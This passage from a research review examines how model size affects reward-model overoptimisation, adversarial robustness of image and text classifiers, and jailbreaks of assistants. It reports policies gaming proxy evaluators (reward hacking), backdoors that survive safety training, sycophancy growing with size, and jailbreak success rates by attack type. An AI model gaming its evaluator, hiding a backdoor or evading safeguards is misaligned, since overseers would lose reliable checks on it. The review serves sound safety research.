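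This result is reassuring for anyone who plans to improve a policy while keeping the same evaluator, but it comes from only two policy sizes, and neither policy was strong enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### The same pattern in other kinds of training

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). These algorithms train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The policy also serves as its own evaluator, because the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the original model works as a reward score. Removing the separate proxy may not remove overoptimisation.

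In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation with all three direct alignment algorithms they tested. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With each algorithm, win rates rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, most models performed best after training on the first quarter of the data, then got worse.

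The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these data don't distinguish between the two laws.

Size had a strong effect. Under the same constraint, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point and started to get worse almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model degraded less, and with one of the algorithms, IPO, it showed little or no overoptimisation. Smaller models also relied more on response length, which explained more of the variation in their implied reward. This fits the idea that larger evaluators depend less on crude shortcuts. But the policy and evaluator are one network here, so they grow together and the experiment can't separate the effects of their sizes.

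Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the training data constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison that favours the first over the second and another that favours the second over the first. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. It can give each a probability of one half, or give both zero and put all the probability on the third response, which never appears in the data. With realistic amounts of text, nearly all possible responses are like the third one. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, there was almost no relationship between how well a model predicted the human comparisons and how good its summaries were.

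The rise and fall still appears in current methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run in which a policy was trained on rubric scores, which depend on how many checklist items a response meets. On unfamiliar medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The score used for training kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most direct recent test of evaluator size. It uses judges that answer in words and applies them to creative writing, which has no answer key. The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on its labels. During policy training, the policy wrote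 two stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and a version of DPO raised the probability of the chosen one.

Among judges that answered without reasoning first, larger ones produced better policies. The researchers scored each policy by its Elo rating under the gold model, averaged over its five best checkpoints. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The gap between 1467 and 1630 means that the gold model would pick the higher-rated policy's stories about 72% of the time. Increasing the judge's size kept improving the result even when the judge was much larger than the policy.

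Results varied less regularly with size among judges that reasoned before answering, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs of stories more often than the judges without reasoning did, but the policies trained against them were worse in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In one run, the policy's rating from the reasoning judge it was trained against rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 501.

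These results also cast some doubt on the idea that policy size doesn't matter. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL, and each setting had only one run. Still, the larger policies peaked sooner, which the earlier experiment did not find.

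### How many comparisons the optimisation can rely on

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the best gain in true quality grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use.

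If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m independent responses is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Selecting with a divergence of K is roughly like picking the best of e^K responses, so even a perfect evaluator can't raise quality by more than σ√(2K). The number of labels also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model the evaluator learns nothing about any others. The most it can do is pick the best response from those comparisons, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

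A developer should therefore let K grow with log M. A smaller K leaves some of the available gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Because log M grows slowly, large increases in labels add little to the KL that the policy can safely use. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many labels only about double the safe KL. Extra labels help more with best-of-n, where the number of responses that can safely be sampled grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

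Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward at any pool size. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation for the three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57%. The law also held with a third of the labels flipped, and with a gentler selection method that imitates reinforcement learning.

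The exact shape is less certain than it looks from these percentages. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better. Each curve is based on ten trained models. The fits are also only for the height of the peak, so they don't confirm that the safe K grows with log M, which is what a developer would want to use. Nobody has yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

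This law doesn't include the evaluator's size. The upper limit holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, so within the theory neither a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy nor a 4-billion-parameter one can beat it. But this limit depends on the assumption that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another. A real reward model has learned a lot about language, facts and code before training on any comparisons, and can judge responses unlike any in its training data. Larger models are generally better at this, so the assumption removes the most likely way size could help. The law is therefore better evidence that labels limit safe optimisation than that size doesn't matter.

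### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

Experiments with a gold model can detect an error only where the proxy and the gold model disagree. If both overrate a confident tone, the policy learns to sound more confident, both scores rise, and the experiment records an improvement.

This matters for the question of size because a larger proxy reproduces the gold model's judgements more closely, including the wrong ones. Suppose the gold model misjudges 10% of pairs. A small proxy disagrees with it on 20% of pairs and a large proxy on 5%, and each rate is the same whether the gold model is right or wrong.

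| | Small proxy | Large proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the experiment reports | 20% | 5% |
| True errors | 26% | 14% |
| Share of true errors that the gold model also makes | 31% | 68% |

The experiment reports a three-quarters drop in errors measured against the gold model, but true errors fall by less than half. Most of the large proxy's remaining errors can't be detected by comparing it with the gold model. The large proxy has copied the gold model more faithfully, and its errors need not be subtle, even though the result looks the same as it would if larger evaluators made fewer but subtler errors.

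Shared errors can also shift the peak. Suppose that errors shared with the gold model add a hidden 0.1 to b for both made-up evaluators, so that the true values are 0.3 and 0.2 instead of the measured 0.2 and 0.1. The larger evaluator's true peak is then at d = 2.5 instead of 5, and overoptimisation starts at about 1,400 responses instead of 200 billion. The larger evaluator is still safer, but a developer who trusted the measured curve would optimise far past the point where quality starts to fall.

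The riddle about holes and water shows that such errors exist. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the pool to 30,000 responses, the proxy's top-scoring answer described a pothole as a weakness in a road that lets water in. The gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", at 0.48, so the experiment counts the change as an improvement.

The stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiment raise the same suspicion on a larger scale. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy checkpoint that the gold model rated highest began with the same line. The gold model and the judges all came from the Qwen3 family, and the judges were trained on the gold model's labels. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar text such models may fall back on preferences they had before this training. If so, the gold model would reward a judge for sharing those preferences.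 When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose the kind the gold model favoured in only 42 of 80 cases, about half. That result doesn't settle whether larger judges really trained better writers, because it compared only the two kinds of judge.

A stronger gold model reduces the problem, but requiring one limits which evaluators researchers can study. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for its smaller proxies and switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for proxies of around 3 billion parameters, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. By that rule, researchers can't use this method to test the most capable evaluator available, whose errors people would have the most trouble noticing.

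Lambert describes an alternative from Anthropic that doesn't need a stronger model. Researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores diverge when the policy exploits quirks found in only one half of the data, but not when it exploits a mistake that the labellers made throughout, because both models learned it.

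Independent checks measure errors better. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human comparisons and scored the results with GPT-4, which had no part in producing the labels, and still found that larger models overoptimised less. The improvement with size is therefore probably not just an effect of copying, although GPT-4 has biases too. Tests in mathematics can use an answer key, which shares no errors with any model but doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound.

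Even with people as the gold standard, some errors would stay hidden. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. They cite an earlier project in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored the fake grasp as a success, and a larger proxy would only have matched the gold model's scores more reliably.

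## Attacking image classifiers of different sizes

Image classifiers avoid part of this problem, because people can usually tell the right answer by looking at the picture. Researchers can also search for a classifier's errors without training a policy to find them. They look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly even though a person would still give the original answer.

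CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dog, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The usual limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers call a change within such a limit a norm-bounded perturbation.

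Changes this small can add up. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by scaling each of an image's 3,072 values to between 0 and 1, multiplying it by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and summing the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the others by the same amount shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.09. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate search.

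RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard attack, which combines four different searches. A network's accuracy under this attack is called its robust accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%.

### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to still give the original answer. In a typical version, the attack starts from a small random change and calculates, for each colour value, which direction would increase the network's error. It moves every value by 2/255 in that direction, pulls back any value that has changed by more than the 8/255 limit, and repeats this ten times. The network then learns from the resulting image, and the next attack targets the updated network. Each training step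 takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Larger networks gain more from this than an ordinary test would show. RobustBench includes three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 using 100 million generated images.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| 28 layers, 36 million parameters | 87.50% | 63.38% |
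| 70 layers, 267 million parameters | 88.74% | 66.10% |

The first two networks are almost equal on unaltered images, but the second is nearly five points better under attack. The smallest network also has a somewhat different design, so size may not explain the whole difference.

### What size, data and computation buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 CIFAR-10 classifiers to measure these effects. They used eight sizes of one architecture, from 6 to 316 million parameters. Image generators supplied up to 100 million training pictures at seven levels of realism, and the networks saw nearly every picture only once. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to the loss, which combines performance on attacked and unaltered images:

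L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E stays the same however large both become. They extrapolated to perfectly realistic training images and estimated A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. They also found that accuracy under attack is about 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Together, these results give the following predictions.

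| Parameters | Training images | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 100 million | 74% |
| 3 billion | 100 million | 76% |
| 300 million | 1 billion | 79% |
| 3 billion | 1 billion | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100 million | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 90% |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold adds about two points, while increasing the number of images tenfold adds more than four. Without more data, even a network of unlimited size would gain only about five points.

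Training computation grows in proportion to model size times the amount of training data (N × D), so with fixed computation, increasing one means reducing the other. With realistic images, it is best to increase both at about the same rate. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, which was too many for its amount of training data. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more data reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. A smaller classifier can therefore be more robust when the computation saved on size is used to train on more data.

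Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest network, which had 366 million parameters, on 500 million images. It correctly classified 73.71% of attacked images, a new record, and 93.68% of unaltered ones. The best ordinary classifiers at the time scored close to 100% on unaltered images.

The predicted plateau near 90% is much less certain than these measurements. It comes from removing the first two terms of the formula and converting what is left, E = 0.48, into an accuracy. A second formula that fits the same experiments puts E at 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. If generated images are only as realistic as the best ones Bartoldson and colleagues had, E is about 0.56, or about 84%. All of these accuracies are well beyond any network trained so far. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is hundreds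 of millions of times the computation behind their record.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with 320 CIFAR-10 networks of 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the training method, the strength of the training attacks and the use of generated images, then took the best network at each level of computation. Among these, robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Under this law, increasing computation tenfold would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, and raising it from 60% to 66% would require roughly 14,000 times the computation.

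This estimate is more pessimistic than Bartoldson and colleagues' and probably too pessimistic. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, and they found that scaling helped more with extra data. Their best network reached only 60.14%. When they copied a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92% and couldn't find out why. That gap is larger than the improvement the law predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so details of training can matter more than scale. Both projects still found that robustness improves with scale, and that scale alone is an impractical way to reach human performance.

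### Attacked images that no longer show their class

An attack limited to 8/255 may still change what a picture shows. To see how often the attack had changed the right answer, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of their research group and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high.

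On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the match is weaker support than it looks because the plateau depends heavily on the formula. The people also got some of the unaltered versions wrong, so the attack doesn't account for all their errors.

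Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers (three people and GPT-4) named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. About 39% of those were deceptive, meaning that most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The rest of the invalid images no longer showed anything clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

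Bad labels therefore account for 28% of the record network's counted errors. That share would probably grow as networks improve. If a better network made 1,000 errors and still failed on the same 727 images, bad labels would account for 73% of its errors. This calculation is only illustrative, because each network faces a new attack built for it. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that images built to fool adversarially trained networks also fool people more easily. An attack on a robust network apparently has to change something that people also rely on.

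This is some of the best evidence that errors become harder to notice as a model becomes more robust, but it doesn't show that all the remaining errors are subtle. On the 1,902 valid images, all of which the network got wrong, the average person was right about 83% of the time. The definition of a valid image inflates this figure, but a human check would still have caught most of these errors. The comparison also favours people, because the attack searched only for the network's weaknesses.

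### Errors that remain obvious to people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for errors without limiting how much the pixels could change. They used four adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator for pictures that the two labelled confidently but differently, for instance as a lion and a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

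The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. On pictures made to have two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair agrees with the person, but a single classifier could have scored much higher. In simulations, one that shared people's categories would have matched them about 86% of the time. The two largest classifiers, with nearly 200 million parameters each, did no better than the smallest, with 45 million.

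Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Larger classifiers tended to be more robust to small pixel changes but didn't agree with people significantly more often. However, a test of only 17 classifiers of varied design could easily miss a modest effect of size. People found most of the pictures easy, so robust classifiers still make errors that an ordinary observer would catch.

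### The records in 2026 and large pretrained models

The CIFAR-10 record has hardly changed since Bartoldson and colleagues set it. RobustBench still ranked their 73.71% first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same ranking in June. Researchers may have stopped submitting networks, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all dated between 2018 and 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

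The best-known ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images, reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. The limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two records aren't comparable. The network also beat earlier ones by about 13 and 14 points under two other limits on the total change, which it hadn't trained against. At least in this case, greater scale also improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks. But the network had more parameters and more data than its predecessors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

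Large pretrained models have seen far more images, which might make adversarial training unnecessary. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 pretrained models of 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, including several trained on images and text together. They recoloured the images, blurred them or covered them with geometric patterns, among other changes, and measured the attack success rate, which is how often these changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A model ten times larger had a rate about 13 percentage points lower. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate by only about 3 points, and by less than 1 point after adjusting for model size. The best model still failed on about 10% of the images it had classified correctly before the changes.

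These attacks were the same for every model and didn't use a model's gradients to search for its weaknesses, so they reveal little about how the models would fare against a determined attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trend would hold against a gradient-based search. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested smaller vision-language models, found that using more computation on each answer can improve ordinary accuracy without improving accuracy under attack. The extra computation helped more when training had already made the model somewhat robust. So far, there is no good evidence that pretraining at scale can replace adversarial training.

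### What carries over to evaluators of text

The warning about ordinary tests also applies to reward models, since those with equal test accuracy can behave very differently once a policy optimises against them. The exponents and the 90% plateau come from one dataset, one architecture and one limit on changes, so they don't carry over. A policy can rewrite its whole answer, so its search is more like the unrestricted one by Reznik and colleagues. It also usually receives only a score, without the evaluator's gradients. Image generators can easily produce millions of labelled pictures, whereas a reward model needs comparisons that reflect what people want. Howe and colleagues have applied adversarial training to language classifiers, so the method can also be used on text.

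Bad labels can distort comparisons between text evaluators too. Suppose that 3% of a test's labels are wrong, and that a small evaluator disagrees with 10% of the labels and a large one with 4%. If both are right on the wrongly labelled cases, their true error rates are 7% and 1%. The large evaluator then makes one-seventh as many errors as the small one, although it appears to make two-fifths as many when scored against the labels. A developer should therefore have people re-examine the remaining disagreements before concluding that an evaluator has stopped improving.

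The idea of an invalid image is harder to transfer to learned evaluators. People's perception more or less defines what a picture shows, so if everyone sees a dog in an altered picture of a horse, a classifier that answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake. Something similar may hold for evaluators of stories, since readers' preferences largely define quality. But a proof or a program can look correct to every reader and still be wrong. If a developer removed such cases from a test because people misjudged them too, the test would miss the errors that human oversight can't catch.

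## Attacking language classifiers and assistants of different sizes

In the closest text equivalent of the image experiments, Howe and colleagues attacked language classifiers of many sizes, then trained the classifiers to resist. Two of their tasks resemble a reward model's work, because the classifier reads two conversations and decides in which one an assistant was more helpful, or more harmless. Most other research on attacks tests whether someone can get an assistant to do what its developer forbids. That is weaker evidence about evaluators, because declining a request and judging an answer are different tasks.

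### Six tasks and a few words of gibberish

Howe and colleagues used two families of open-weight models. Their Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparisons within the family isolate the effect of size well. The Qwen2.5 classifiers had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 models are much stronger than Pythia models of similar size, but their developers published less about their training.

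The six tasks were judging helpfulness, judging harmlessness, spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The Qwen2.5 classifiers did only the first four. Each attack added a short string to the end of the input. One chose the string at random, another searched for one using the classifier's gradients, and a third searched without gradients.

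The strings are mostly gibberish, and a person who saw one at the end of an email could still tell whether the email was spam. Howe and colleagues confirmed this by checking a sample by hand. The experiment therefore measures gross errors. An automatic check may still miss these errors, since one of the attacks got past a filter the researchers built to catch improbable text.

As in the image tests, the attack success rate covers only inputs that the classifier judged correctly before the attack, so a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. But both kinds of mistake affect the people who use an evaluator. On harmlessness, the smallest Pythia classifier was right about 59% of the time before any attack, and the largest about 69%. If an attack then overturned half of each classifier's correct judgements, the smallest would be right on about 30% of pairs and the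 largest on about 34%.

### Size without adversarial training

Size alone did not consistently make classifiers harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient-guided search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference.

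Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness. They were no more robust on spam, and it was unclear whether they were more robust on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower.

Helpfulness and harmlessness, the two tasks that resemble a reward model's work, were also among the easiest to attack. To keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, Howe and colleagues allowed ten search steps on spam, film reviews and passwords, but only two on helpfulness, harmlessness and word length. The helpfulness and harmlessness classifiers were probably fragile because they were barely competent. None reached 75% accuracy on either task, so these results may not apply to a good reward model.

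More searching helped the attacker at every model size. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew roughly as a power of the attacker's computation. If the exponent were 0.5, four times the computation would double the odds, raising a success rate of 1% to about 2%, or one of 50% to about 67%. The exponent was often smaller for larger classifiers, so extra computation helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, and the search without gradients showed the opposite trend on spam.

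How much protection a larger classifier gives depends on who supplies the computation for the attack. Every attempt involves running the classifier, so attacking a larger one always takes more computation, which may deter an outside attacker. But when a developer trains a policy against an evaluator, the developer supplies the computation and the policy simply receives the scores. The number of attempts is then a better measure of protection than the amount of computation. Larger Pythia classifiers took more attempts to fool than small ones, but Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number.

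### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then applied the defence that works for images. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the altered examples to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually held steady or improved, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose some accuracy.

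Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation in total, because each round used more. Large and small classifiers improved at similar rates, so any initial advantage persisted but didn't grow.

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks an evaluator will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks they hadn't seen. Training against the gradient-guided search protected classifiers of every size against the weaker search, which doesn't use gradients. Training against random strings helped much less. It reduced the success rate of the gradient-guided search from above 95% to below 75% for small classifiers, and helped large ones less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small classifiers benefited from learning something simple about odd endings, while larger ones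 needed harder examples to improve.

Size did help when the attack changed slightly. After training on strings at the end of the text, the classifiers faced strings inserted 90% of the way through. Large classifiers kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. No classifier was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning, but Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one set of trained classifiers. A policy that rewrites its whole answer departs even further from the training attacks, so the result for strings at the beginning is probably the better guide to how adversarially trained evaluators would fare against such a policy.

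### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

Robustness also depends on how much computation the attacker and defender each use. For each size of Pythia classifier, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on spam against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The line's slope, sometimes called the offence-defence slope, is the percentage by which the attacker must increase computation when the defender uses 1% more. At a slope of 1, the attacker must double its computation whenever the defender does.

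Every slope was below 1, so at any fixed model size, the attacker could keep pace with a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling its own. If the slope is 0.7, for example, the attacker has to multiply its compute by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, each time the defender doubles. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker only 128 times as much.

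The lines also shift as classifiers grow, with a larger classifier taking more compute to attack for the same adversarial training compute. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute on adversarial training and also switches to a larger classifier that takes three times as much compute to attack at any given level of training. With a slope of 0.7, the compute needed for an attack rises by a factor of 3 × 10^0.7, or about 15. The attacker has to increase compute by a larger factor than the defender did, even though the slope at each size is still below 1.

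Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers had the advantage at every size they studied, but that defenders could gain it in the long run if the trend continues. This is less reassuring for evaluators for three reasons. The trend was less favourable to defenders when the attack was unfamiliar. The computation counted for defence leaves out the larger model's initial training, which takes far more computation than the defence itself. And when attacks are measured in computation, some of the shift towards defenders occurs because larger models take more computation to run, which doesn't hinder a policy that is given its scores without having to compute them.

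Defenders are in a better position than the slopes alone indicate, because the attack compute is measured for a single input, whereas the developer runs adversarial training once and it protects against all later attacks of the same kind. An outside attacker who needs thousands of successes must repeat the attack thousands of times, unless one string works on many inputs.

### How the cost of defence grows with size

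In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used Howe and colleagues' published data to estimate how quickly the computation needed for defence grows. Canale fixed the method of analysis before looking at the results. Defence here meant bringing the success rate of a strong gradient-guided attack down to 10% and keeping it there at the next check, without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy.

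On spam, with eight Pythia classifiers of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed to defend a classifier grew as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. A classifier ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the larger classifier needs about 38% as many. The two results agree because each example takes about ten times as much computation to process, and 0.38 × 10 is close to 4.

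Defending a larger classifier takes more computation, but this grows more slowly than the computation for Pythia's initial training, which is proportional to N. Defence took about 0.3% of the initial training computation for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest. The rise in absolute computation and the fall in its share of initial training also explain how Howe and colleagues could find larger classifiers less efficient to defend while Canale concludes that scaling helps.

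The exponent was lower on the other tasks, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, although the last estimate is too uncertain to rule out an exponent near 1. Canale did not analyse helpfulness or harmlessness, the two tasks most like a reward model's work. After training on random strings, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target, and the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. The exponent therefore applies only to training methods that can reach the target.

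The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with size. To keep compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest classifier 60 rounds and the largest in this comparison far fewer, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small ones. Canale thinks this probably made small classifiers seem to need more compute to defend, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest classifiers had the same number of rounds, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent was too low. There is also weak evidence that the exponent rises with size, so extending the law to today's largest models would be risky.

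In a second experiment, Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models, so that a particular trigger in the prompt made them give a hostile reply. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the training left out the trigger, as it would if nobody knew about it, the backdoor survived as many as 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The backdoor sat in a part of the model that safety training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually persistent. Still, adversarial training has the same limitation, since it can only use errors that someone has found.

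Some errors became more common with size. Before any corrective training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with a user's stated opinion 61% of the time, compared with 96% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, the share of false answers on a test of common misconceptions fell from 53% to 12%. These models were answering multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that larger judges would also defer more to an opinion in the text they grade. But the result supports the claim that larger models can acquire new weaknesses while losing old ones.

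### Why refusals are different from judgements

A successful attack on an assistant, known as a jailbreak, doesn't prove that the same model would fail as an evaluator. An assistant chooses what to write, while an evaluator judges a text that already exists. An assistant may comply with a disguised request that it would have labelled as harmful if asked to classify it. Assistants can also become harder to attack by refusing more often. This doesn't work for evaluators, because an evaluator that rejects every answer doesn't help anyone choose between them.

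Refusals also depend heavily on safety training. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 assistants as well as classifiers, and the larger assistants were consistently more robust. They attribute the difference from the classifier results to safety training, which the classifiers hadn't had. Before any attack, the smallest assistant refused 56% of harmful requests and the largest refused 98%.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) examined whether size protects assistants equally against attacks that need little computation and those that need a lot. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 assistant with 200 harmful requests, counted how many succeeded within ten attempts, and measured the computation needed to succeed on half of them. They used three attacks: a gradient-guided search, a second language model that rewrote the request after each failure, and a set of ready-made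 disguises for the request.

| Attack | Success at 0.5 billion parameters | Success at 7 billion parameters | Increase in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 99% | 73% | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another model | 99% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made disguises | 99% | 94% | 2.8 times |

Greater size helped against the attack that needs a lot of computation but did little against those that need less. The increases in computation exaggerate this contrast. The larger assistant takes about 15 times as much computation to run, which probably accounts for much of the 20-fold increase. The totals also include the computation used by a fixed-size judge that checks every reply, which makes the increases for the less intensive attacks look smaller. The success rates are not affected by either factor and show the same pattern.

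The attack in which a model rewrites the request most resembles a policy learning from an evaluator's feedback, because each attempt builds on the last result and needs no gradients. Size helped least against this attack. If evaluators behave like assistants in this respect, a larger evaluator could look much more robust under a gradient-guided attack without being much safer to train a policy against. None of the experiments above made this comparison on reward models of different sizes, and the largest assistant tested had only 7 billion parameters.

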